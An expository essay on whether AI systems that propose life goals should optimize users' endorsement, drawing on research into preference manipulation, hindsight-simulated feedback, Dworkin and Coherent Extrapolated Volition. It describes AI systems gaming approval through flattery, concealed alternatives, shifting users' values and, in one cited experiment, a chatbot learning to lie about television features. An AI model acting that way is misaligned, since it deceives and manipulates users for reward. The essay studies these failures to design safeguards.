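The recommenders under selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender's predictions can improve because it has learned about its users or because its users have become easier to predict, and selecting for accuracy rewards both. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result is that selection accelerated it. They selected for accuracy, whereas a life-design company would select for approval, but the same reasoning applies.

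There is some evidence of a related effect in current language models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled several answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, to pick the best. The preference model sometimes picked an answer that risked disempowering the user when answers without that risk were available. The tendency was not strong, and the prompts were artificial.

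### Six routes to engineered endorsement

Changing what a person values is only one way to raise approval without proposing a better goal. A system under pressure to raise approval could end up taking any of these routes:

- *Proposing goals that are easy to love.* A system suggests that a retired engineer walk 6,000 steps a day, which he manages and is glad of. It could have suggested a choir, which he would have struggled with for a year and valued more. He is right to approve of the walking, but his approval is no evidence that it was the better suggestion.
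- *Flattery.* A coach tells a user that his first short story shows rare promise, and he rates the goal of writing highly because it comes with compliments. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings can push language models towards whatever wins the rater over, including flattery and an authoritative tone.
- *Hiding alternatives.* Ana is more likely to be glad of the league if she never hears about the furniture course. This can happen without any deliberate concealment, if the system just stops showing options that few people have taken up. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that recommenders trained on users who had already seen recommendations made behaviour more uniform without making users better off.
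- *Shifting the person's standards.* Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player can carry onions or plates and comes to enjoy whichever he carries. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximizes his enjoyment would have reason to block the plates until he gives up and learns to love onions.
- *Choosing when and how to ask.* An app that asks Ana about the league on the evening of a win will get a better answer than one that asks after a dull month. Wording matters as well. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same.
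- *Keeping the users who approve.* Suppose 60 of a system's 100 users are glad of their goals, and 30 of the other 40 quit. Approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 86%, although nobody's year has improved. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Their ratings would be missing from any later survey of such use.

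Critics worry most that a system will shift a person's standards, because her own reflection then no longer protects her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI system might faithfully pursue someone's stated objective while gradually making her less able to revise it. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), there is still little direct evidence that deployed commercial systems shape people's long-term preferences, though experiments have found that biased chatbots and writing assistants shift people's opinions, even against their existing political leanings.

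The other routes matter because a limit on influence might not prevent them. The values of the retired engineer and the 60 contented users need not change. A developer could remove every incentive to change what people value and still end up with a system that proposes easy goals and loses its critics.

### Would a shorter horizon help?

In Ana's case, the league scores highest on the real-time objective only if the system adds up her ratings over more than eight months. One remedy is to shorten the system's horizon so that it never benefits from the approval it cultivates. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

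A short horizon can help by ruling out kinds of influence that take time. If it takes two months to change Ana, the change can't happen within a one-month training episode. A short horizon can also help by removing the incentive for influence that remains possible. The system can convert Bob in one step, but on the real-time objective this increases total reward only if there are at least two more steps in which to receive his approval.

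The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon can miss the later harm from its influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows real news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A life-design system with a one-week horizon might similarly propose thrilling challenges that people abandon within a month.

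Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may introduce other problems, such as addictive use, which takes longer to develop. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a craze that wears off. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who discovered the problem at 10 steps could fix it by switching to 5 or 16, but might create a different problem.

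Some ways of winning approval also work over the shortest horizon. Flattery can succeed within a single reply. The final objective rewards converting Bob after one step, and it favors putting Ana in the league by 10 points to 6 as soon as the two months of shaping are over.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a recommender plans only one recommendation at a time, but the watch time it predicts depends on everything it will recommend afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, it will tend towards the policy a long-range planner would choose, provided its predictions are accurate enough. They may not be, since users and content keep changing. A life-design system that always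 makes the suggestion with the highest predicted gladness after one year would also plan only one suggestion at a time, and retraining could move it towards a long-range policy in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues found that selection can undo short-sightedness too. In their game, cooperating loses a learner half a point now and gains it one extra point next round. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. When the experimenters repeatedly copied the highest scorers in a large population, the learners often came to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its current round. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another, largely prevented this, but the same method did not work well in the news simulation.

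Even a reliably short horizon would have serious drawbacks in a system meant to help people with their lives. Planning one month at a time, the system would keep Ana out of the league because −3 is worse than +3, but if she had already come to love the league, it would keep her there because +5 is better than +1. It would also reject any goal that is miserable for two months and rewarding for years afterwards, as many people would describe learning the violin.

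## The case for improving the conditions under which endorsement is given

Someone can accept the critics' calculation and still think that endorsement is the right target. The puzzle league scores higher than furniture only when the system takes the score from Ana after it has changed her. A developer could therefore keep the target but take the score from a version of Ana who is better placed to judge. This might be Ana after she has seen how things turned out, Ana before the system influenced her, or a wiser, simulated Ana.

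### Asking after the consequences

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. Raters mostly judge an answer right after reading it, when they can only guess how the advice will work out. The answer itself influences that guess, so a chatbot can get a better rating by raising false hopes.

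Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the rater has seen the outcome. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be costly and unethical, so they simulate the outcomes instead, and call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They start from the user's utility once the conversation has ended at step $k$:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

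Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $r$ measures how good that step is by the user's preferences $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. This $\theta$ is narrower than the one in a DR-MDP because it covers only preferences, while the user's beliefs and moods belong to a separate state of mind, $z$.

Let $EU(s, z; \theta)$ be the utility the user can expect, starting from world state $s$ and state of mind $z$. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the *foresight value*:

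$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

The average runs over $b(\cdot \mid z)$, what the user believes about the world after talking to the chatbot. The *hindsight value* replaces that belief with the prediction of a world model, a program that simulates what happens next:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

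$P^W$ is the world model's prediction, and $z^W$ is the information it is based on. Developers can keep the chatbot's words out of $z^W$. If the chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the lie changes what he believes but not the outcome the world model predicts if he buys it. The lie can affect the hindsight value only by changing what he does, in this case by leading him to buy the wrong television.

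Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The user, played by a language model, had to ask about the features. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when a suitable option was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

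As RLHF training went on in the shopping setting, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. One chatbot ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. For example, it learned to tell a shopper who needed 8K that two of the televisions had it when none did. The same model trained with hindsight said that none did. Its true utility was higher, at 0.18, but its satisfaction score was only 0.41, so a company that looked only at satisfaction would have released the chatbot that gave false information.

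Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
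|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differed, so people could not tell at the time which one was misleading them. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot that was not trained on them, which suggests that honest advice also makes immediate satisfaction a better measure of true utility.

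The simulation need not be very accurate. In one comparison, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced a simulator ten times its size. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulation. It could still learn to steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates. This matters little when the simulator is predicting whether a television has 8K resolution, but considerably more when it is predicting how a year of someone's life would go.

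### Hindsight when the rater has changed

Liang and colleagues also prove that, with enough hindsight, ratings come arbitrarily close to those of a rater who has seen all the consequences. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, those she misses can account for at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two courses of action. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a rater with a year of hindsight could miss up to about 25% of that difference, and one with five years less than 0.2%.

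But the proof holds $\theta$ fixed. The user has the same preferences when judging the outcome as when asking for advice, so the result covers distorted predictions but not altered values. The experiments have the same limit because the experimenters gave the shoppers their requirements. A chatbot could lie to them about resolution, but it had no opportunity to persuade them that resolution doesn't matter.

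Suppose the life-design system falsely tells Ana that league prizes will cover her rent. A simulated year would reveal the error, and the system would do worse for having made the claim. Encouragement and early wins, however, change what she values. By December she really rates the league at +5 a month, and an accurate simulation would show that. Asking her then amounts to using the final objective, which favours the league by 60 to 36. Better simulation wouldn't help, because it would only predict her new enthusiasm more reliably.

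Leaving the system's words out of the simulation would not help either, because a life-design system keeps talking to Ana all year, and those conversations are part of the year being simulated. Leaving them out works for a purchase, where the advice ends before the consequences begin. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer situations with many stages will need simulations that respond to the user's interactions as they unfold.

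Hindsight is also biased when no AI is involved. Kanwal and Tran review psychological studies in which people who have chosen between two options come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect is most common when their preferences were already weak or uncertain, as they are likely to be for someone who asks a chatbot what to do with her life. Ana would probably judge either year a little too favorably after choosing it.

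A developer could avoid some of this by showing the simulated years to Ana as she is now. She could watch herself struggle with dovetail joints in March of one year and celebrate a league win in November of the other, and then rate both by her present standards. She would know how each year went, but the system would not have changed her tastes.

### Asking the earlier self

To let Ana's present self decide, a developer would use what Carroll and colleagues call the *initial objective*. With $r_t(\theta)$ again standing for the score that someone in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, it is:

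$$U_{\text{initial}} = r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_0) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_0)$$

Ana as she is now scores the furniture year at 36 and the league year at −36, so the system gains nothing by getting her to love the league. Developers do something similar when they learn a user's preferences once and then train a system against that fixed record.

The drawback is that the system holds people to views they might have outgrown, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on a record of his preferences. If he approved of some unhealthy habits of thought when the developers made that record, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Bob's case is worse, because if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers collected his ratings, the system would try to convert him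 back whenever he recovered.

Collecting new ratings from time to time may not free people from a state the system has kept them in, because they will tend to ask to stay there. The method also depends heavily on when the first ratings were recorded. If the developers first asked Ana about her tastes after an earlier version of the product had drawn her into the league, her "initial" self would rate the league 60 and furniture 12.

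People's standards change over a lifetime, even without outside influence. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults care more about close relationships. Few people of fifty would therefore want a system to plan their lives using the ratings they gave at seventeen.

A system that ignores future preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. The initial objective scores everything by Derek's original preferences, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This changes his preferences as a side effect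 of satisfying the old ones, and the poet he becomes rates every step at −10.

Some readers will think the assistant is right at first. Derek said he wanted to write poetry whether or not it made him happy, and a friend might well take him at his word. But the assistant seems wrong to keep pushing after he has tried that life and turned against it, because by then he knows something his earlier self did not.

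Present Ana might also have views about how she changes. She might be glad to come to love the league through friends she made there, but object to a system arranging early wins for her. None of these objectives can represent these views, because they score what happens at each step and not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate such changes directly.

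The earlier self's preferences are not always clear either. Kanwal and Tran point to evidence that people form many preferences on the spot, and that their answers depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If Ana has never made a chair or entered a tournament, her +3 and −3 may reflect little more than how the developer asked the question.

### Asking the self she would have become

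A middle course between Ana now and Ana after a year with the system is to ask the Ana who would have existed without it. She would be free of lock-in, since she could change her mind, and the system would have had no part in changing it. Carroll and colleagues call this the *natural-shifts objective*:

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \, r_t(\theta)$$

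Each step is scored as the person would have scored it at that time if the system had done nothing. Her score could depend on her cognitive state by then, so the scores are averaged across the possible states, weighted by how likely each one was. If Charlie would have come to question his habits of thought by the summer even if his chatbot had done nothing, then each step from the summer onwards gets the score he would have given it while questioning those habits.

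Scoring a plan by the preferences a person would have had without the system's help works well when people would have changed for the better on their own, and badly when they would not. Suppose Ana, out of work and without help, would keep her present tastes for six months and then lose heart. She would rate furniture-making at +3 a month for the first six months and −1 a month after that, and doing nothing at 0 once discouraged. A full year of furniture-making then scores 6 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 12, while six months of furniture-making followed by nothing scores 18. The system therefore scores higher by dropping the project after six months, even if the real Ana still enjoys it and would rate it +3, because it uses the ratings she would have given without help.

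The natural-shifts objective does not rule out influence either. If Derek would have kept his ambition on his own, a system optimizing this objective pushes him into poetry, just as it would under the initial objective.

A developer could instead forbid influence outright. Carroll and colleagues' *constrained objective* adds up real-time scores, but it allows only policies under which the person develops exactly as she would have without the system:

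$$\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{RT}}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This does stop the league from winning the way it did. The system can't get the +5 a month because it isn't allowed to change Ana into someone who would give it. Bob keeps his old opinions, and Derek never becomes a poet.

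Taken literally, though, the rule forbids almost everything a life-design system is meant to do. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so the system may not tell Ana about a furniture course unless she would have heard of it at the same time without the system. It also includes moods, so if she would have become discouraged in July, the system may not cheer her up. The literature teacher and the programme in Andhra Pradesh would both break the rule. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under the rule is to do nothing.

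A looser version of the rule might allow small departures, or new information but not new tastes. Someone would then have to decide which departures count as small and which tastes a person acquired merely by learning something. The rule was meant to make such judgements about legitimate influence unnecessary.

### Asking about one step at a time

The *myopic objective* counts only the present person's score for the present step, $r_t(\theta_t)$. It has the shortest possible horizon and the same drawbacks as other short horizons.

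How much the myopic objective protects against influence depends on when the developer collects the score. Over a single step, it differs from the final objective only in using the person's standards from before the step rather than after it. Bob's first conspiracy video, for example, gets −100 by his old standards and +100 by his new ones. People rate a chatbot's answer only after reading it, which may be why Carroll and colleagues list ordinary RLHF as resembling both objectives. A developer who asks for a rating after one seemingly harmless step may therefore get it from a user whom that step has just persuaded.

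Ana could rate the proposal before the system argues for it. This would prevent the system from persuading her, but she would also miss its explanation and have to judge a year of furniture-making from the proposal's title alone.

### Asking an idealized self

The judges considered so far are people Ana is, will be or might have been, and all of them can be ignorant or confused. A developer could choose a single set of standards, $\theta^*$, as the right one and score every step by it. Carroll and colleagues call this the *privileged objective*:

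$$U_{\text{privileged}} = r_0(\theta^*) + r_1(\theta^*) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta^*)$$

They see nothing wrong with this if the standards are good. But someone has to pick the standards, and scoring by them can still turn the actual person into someone who hates the result, as happened to Derek.

A natural candidate for $\theta^*$ is what Ana would want if she were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He had in mind a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity and argued against starting from individuals' separate wishes, so applying the idea to one person's goals departs from his purpose. Still, several of his examples concern one person. In one, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew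 where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky goes beyond missing facts to ask what we would want if we thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at the plan if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Similarly, if much of Ana's pleasure in the league came from humiliating a former colleague, and she wished she were not like that, an idealized Ana might give the pleasure less weight.

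Yudkowsky names three things that make such extrapolation unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Ana's wiser self might prefer furniture or the league depending on which books she happened to read first.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants a banana only when he hasn't got one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. If Ana would choose furniture on learning that the course is free, she will agree as soon as she hears it. At a great enough distance, she could not understand the conclusion at all.

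Distance is a serious worry because people's concerns depend so much on their circumstances. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The scientist wonders whether a large enough random board could end up with every cell off. A procedure that gave the hunter-gatherer the scientist's knowledge might also give him the scientist's ambitions, which he would have little reason to regard as his own.

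Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend, Fred, should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to meddle for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would give a powerful AI more latitude, since he did not think it helpful for the AI to grant a disastrous wish merely because Fred had refused to listen to its warnings. But he wanted the objections of a person's distant future self to carry much more weight than its positive demands. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp now, that may be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. By the end of the essay, he doubted whether the initial design should include this rule.

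A developer who followed that advice would let an idealized Ana warn against goals but not choose them. To use her as a target, the developer would need her positive verdicts, which depend on how she is idealized.

Two idealized versions of Ana could both know more than the real Ana and still choose differently. One reads everything about the league, interviews fifty of its members, and chooses furniture. Another plays for a year, on the grounds that nobody really knows an activity from the outside. She acquires new tastes along with her knowledge and chooses the league. We would need an independent standard for judging the league to say that the year of play distorted her judgement, and the idealized self was supposed to provide that standard.

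We could ask Ana which kind of reflection she trusts, but she may have no settled view, or she may trust a bad method, such as one that protects her from unwelcome facts. We could ask which method she would trust if she were idealized, but then we would need a method of idealizing her. It doesn't help much to require that she approve of the method after it has changed her, because the Ana who loves the league would gladly approve of the year in which she learned to love it, and a brainwashed person could likewise approve of the brainwashing.

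Defenders can reply that this uncertainty has limits. Different ways of idealizing Ana might lead to different conclusions about furniture and the league but all rule out staking her savings on a lottery. When many reasonable methods lead to the same conclusion, that is a good reason to act on it, even if none of them has special authority. This reply is convincing for terrible goals, but a life-design system mostly chooses between decent ones, where we should expect less agreement. A company that had to settle on one idealization could also try several and keep the one that most often favored its product.

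### Asking a model of the person's reflection

No developer can interview an idealized Ana, so the practical approach is to train a model to predict what she would say. Researchers have built some of the parts. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead people through a reflective dialogue about how an AI system should act. It draws on consumer research in which people who considered trade-offs and other points of view gave more stable accounts of their preferences. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) describes a model that uses a user's profile and situation to critique and score each step of an assistant's work. The sum of those scores is used as a reward for training the assistant.

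A model like this would solve the shortage of data, because a system could query it about thousands of goals before speaking to Ana. The developer could also use it to explore questions she will never get to answer, such as how she would regard the league after a frank account of the furniture course, or after learning that the system had timed her early wins. If the model predicted that she would feel used, the league would get a low score and the system would have to propose something else.

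The training data comes from dialogue, and Kanwal and Tran argue that drawing out someone's preferences is already an intervention in them. If a language model asks Ana why creative work matters to her, she may come to care more about it, and the predictor will then learn a preference that the interviewer helped to create.

Prediction errors are a larger problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a gold reward, $r^*$, which would reflect a user's preferences perfectly, from the proxy reward, $\tilde{r}$, that developers actually have. The two differ because people label examples inconsistently and because training a reward model involves chance. A common way to train an assistant $\pi$ is to maximize the proxy, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

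$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{r}(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the reply and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards a reply equally for being good and for being one that the predictor overrates.

The second kind of success grows with search. Suppose the scores Ana would really give the possible goals have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the predictor makes random errors of the same size. The best-looking of ten goals will seem about 2.2 points better than average but really be about 1.1 points better. The best-looking of a thousand will seem about 4.6 points better but really be about 2.3 points better. The larger search finds Ana a better goal, but it also doubles the overestimate, from about 1.1 points to about 2.3.

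Random errors like these are the mild case. A predictor might instead consistently overrate goals that come with inspiring descriptions, for example, because people in the training dialogues liked such descriptions. Training would then lead the system to write more of them, regardless of how good the goals were. The penalty limits how far the system can go in that direction, but it also limits the search for better goals.

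This failure can happen without the system changing Ana. It could propose a year that the predictor wrongly expects her to approve of, and she might be miserable throughout. She could expose the mistake by saying so. But if the developer then retrains the predictor on what she says, the system can again raise its score by influencing her answer.

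## The case for using endorsement as a check and not as a goal

Changing who gives the endorsement, or when, does not stop a system from influencing it. A developer could instead give the system an objective other than endorsement and still require the user's considered approval of its proposals.

Two independent arguments support using endorsement as a check and not as a goal. The first is that a goal can't make someone's life better if she rejects it on reflection, but her approval isn't enough to show that it does. The second is that approval is good evidence only as long as nobody optimizes for it.

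### Endorsement as a condition of value

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Foundations of Liberal Equality*, a lecture published in 1990, and in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. Dworkin held this constitutive view and rejected what he called the additive view, on which some things make a person's life better whatever she thinks of them, and her approval adds further value.

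One of Dworkin's cases is a gay man who gives up the life he would have led because the law would punish him for it. Dworkin says the law has not improved the man's life if he never comes to see his new life as the better one. The argument had a political purpose. *How Liberal is Liberal Equality?* describes the lecture as an attempt to base liberalism on a view about how to live, instead of treating it as a compromise to keep social peace.

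Dworkin also thought that people can be wrong about how to live, so endorsement does not guarantee a good life. If endorsement is only a condition that a goal must meet, a system has no reason to increase it once the condition is met. Praising Ana until she approves of furniture-making more strongly would not give her a better year.

Dworkin required endorsement to be genuine. If every endorsement counted, a state could combine penalties and rewards until someone sincerely endorsed their new life, and brainwashing would be an acceptable way to improve people. He held that endorsement is not genuine if the means of securing it left the person less able to reflect on the merits of the change. He thought that threats of punishment have this effect, so the conversions they produce don't count, even when sincere.

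Ratings can't show whether an endorsement meets this condition. A good literature teacher and a flatterer may earn the same gratitude, but the teacher's pupil becomes a better judge of books, including those the teacher recommended. Ana's case is mixed. Encouragement that she can argue with leaves her judgement intact. But if the system secretly matched her with weak opponents, her early wins gave her a false idea of her talent, which is one of the things she needs to weigh. A developer could look for this damage by asking users to make the best case against their own goal. If Ana could do that in January but can't in December, despite a year's more experience, the developer has less reason to trust her high rating.

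Dworkin did allow some pressure toward activities a person has not yet endorsed. A child whose parents make him practise music will probably be glad of it later, and if he never is, he has lost little. But the pressure must be brief and must leave his choices largely open in case he never approves. By that standard, a system could push Ana to try the league for a few weeks, but not if the enrolment deadline for the furniture course would pass in the meantime.

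*Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of Dworkin, calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary. If a child's eventual thanks can justify making him practise, it is fair to ask why an adult's thanks can't justify a longer or firmer intervention. The limits are easier to defend if we treat endorsement as evidence that a change was good. If the intervention impaired someone's judgement, she might approve of a bad change as readily as a good one, so her approval is weak evidence.

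According to the same critique, Dworkin concentrates on profound convictions, although people often hold fairly unreflective ones, which the law inevitably helps to shape. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do with her life may well be in this position. If Ana has no settled view about furniture or puzzles, the constraint rules out very little when the system proposes a goal. It becomes more useful once she has tried the goal and has something to reflect on.

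A more basic objection is that some things improve a person's life whether or not the person agrees. A man may call schooling a waste of time even though he can read his lease and his doctor's letters only because a teacher ignored his complaints. A composer may decide during a long depression that her music is worthless, and never change her mind. If the music is superb, it seems harsh to say that writing it added nothing to her life.

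A defender of Dworkin can reply that reading is good for the man as a means to keeping his home and understanding his illness, both of which he endorses. The composer's case is harder to explain. The defender could say that her music was valuable to listeners but not to her, but many people will find this unconvincing. The defender could also say that depression, like a threat, impaired her reflection, so her rejection shouldn't count. This is more plausible, but it replaces what she thought with what she would have thought if she had been well, and someone has to decide which idealized self to consult.

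A developer can adopt the constraint without settling this dispute. People usually do a project badly, or drop it, if they think it is pointless. So in most cases users would lose little from a rule against pushing goals they reject, even if Dworkin's theory has exceptions. People like the composer would lose the most, because a system that took her at her word would stop suggesting music.

### Keeping the signal independent

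The argument about measurement doesn't depend on any theory of what makes a life good. Endorsement is usually good evidence because the things that lead people to approve of how they spent a year, such as friends, growing skill and absorbing work, also tend to make it good. Optimizing a system for endorsement rewards it for finding other causes of approval. Those causes exist anyway, but unless something selects for them, they don't especially favour what the system proposes.

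The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues demonstrates this on a small scale. The chatbot had learned to raise only people's immediate ratings, so the ratings they gave after seeing the outcome revealed that it was misleading.

Machine-learning researchers routinely keep some data out of training and use it only to test the finished model. A life-design company could do something similar with its users' judgements. Suppose an independent body, such as a university group, draws names at random from everyone who ever accepted one of the system's proposals. It contacts Ana on a date that neither she nor the system could predict. An interviewer describes other ways she could have spent the year, using frank accounts from people who tried them. He explains how the system came to propose the league, including what its developers trained it to maximize and how it timed its encouragement. He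 asks whether she is glad of the year only after she has heard all this.

These precautions matter even though nobody trains the system on her answer, because the same tricks may also raise whatever the system does learn to increase, such as monthly use of the app.

A body separate from the company should ask people whether they endorse their goals, because the company could word the questions to get favorable answers, and its engineers might be tempted to train on the responses. The body should also sample everyone who took up a goal, including those who quit. Otherwise, a system could improve its results by driving away the people who disliked its proposals.

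If the date of Ana's verdict is unpredictable, the system can't choose to influence her just before she gives it. It could still win her over early and keep her that way, so a random date does not protect against lasting changes in her values.

The rival proposals guard against approval that a person gives only because they know of nothing better. The retired engineer may be glad of his 6,000 steps a day until he hears about the choir. A fair comparison is difficult, though, because he can learn little from a description about what a year in a choir would be like, and an interviewer who oversells the alternatives could produce regret as artificial as any approval the system produced.

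Telling people how the system chose the goal should expose influence that works only while they are unaware of it. This applies Bruckner's requirement that people reflect on how they came to have a preference. If Ana loves the league because she thinks she won her first matches through talent, she may like it less when she learns that the system picked weak opponents for her.

Interviewers could measure this by giving the explanation to a random half of the sample before asking for a verdict. Suppose 80% of the people who don't hear it are glad of their goals, but only 55% of those who do. Much of the approval then depended on ignorance, unless people just dislike hearing that an algorithm had a part in their lives. To separate these possibilities, interviewers could run the same test on users who chose their own goals and used the app only to schedule reminders. If approval drops by 20 points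 when those users hear how the scheduling worked, most of the original 25-point drop probably comes from a general dislike of algorithms being involved.

A disclosure test would miss a sufficiently deep change in values. If Ana has come to care about winning above everything else, she may be grateful for the system's cleverness even after full disclosure.

Keeping her yearly verdict out of training doesn't guarantee that it is independent either. If training on monthly ratings has led the system to make Ana love the league, she will still love it when the interviewer calls. Like hindsight, a held-out verdict can expose false claims and short-lived enthusiasm, but it is much less effective against a system that has learned to change what people value.

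### Requiring every self to agree

An interviewer can talk only to the Ana who exists. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, *unambiguous desirability*, which gives a veto to everyone she could become. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to everything that happens under policy $\pi$. The policy passes if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

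where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state the person could reach. The system may influence her, but only if each of those selves would rate the result at least as highly as inaction.

Doing nothing always passes, so Carroll and colleagues add a requirement meant to pick a better policy when one is available. The chosen policy must be Pareto efficient among those that pass, which means no other passing policy scores higher with one self without scoring lower with another. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

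The totals below use the monthly ratings from Ana's example.

| Policy for the year | Ana now | Ana after shaping | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Furniture | 36 | 12 | Yes |
| League | −36 | 60 | No |
| Six months of each | 0 | 36 | Yes |

Furniture passes because both selves prefer it to nothing. The league fails because present Ana rates it at −36, and her future self's enthusiasm cannot make up for that. The real-time and final objectives both chose the league, so requiring unambiguous desirability blocks the kind of influence that most worried the critics.

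The last row shows a limit to that protection. Present Ana gives −18 to six months in the league and +18 to six months of furniture. These scores add up to her score for doing nothing. The shaped Ana prefers the mixed year to a full year of furniture, so both plans are Pareto efficient and ParetoUD doesn't rank one above the other. A system could therefore offset half a year of changing Ana's tastes with half a year of furniture, which present Ana values.

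Carroll and colleagues point out that in many settings only inaction satisfies the rule. This seems right for Bob, whose original self would reject any conspiracy theories. But Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so her AI trainer may never encourage her to exercise. Kanwal and Tran also expect the rule to recommend inaction often in real situations, and they conclude that robustness alone makes alignment trivial.

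This happens because a single possible self is enough to block a plan. Suppose Ana could, in unlucky circumstances, turn against woodwork and rate it at −1 a month. That self would rate the furniture year at −12, so furniture would fail too, even if she is very unlikely to become that person. A more persuasive system could turn Ana into a wider range of selves, any one of whom could block a plan.

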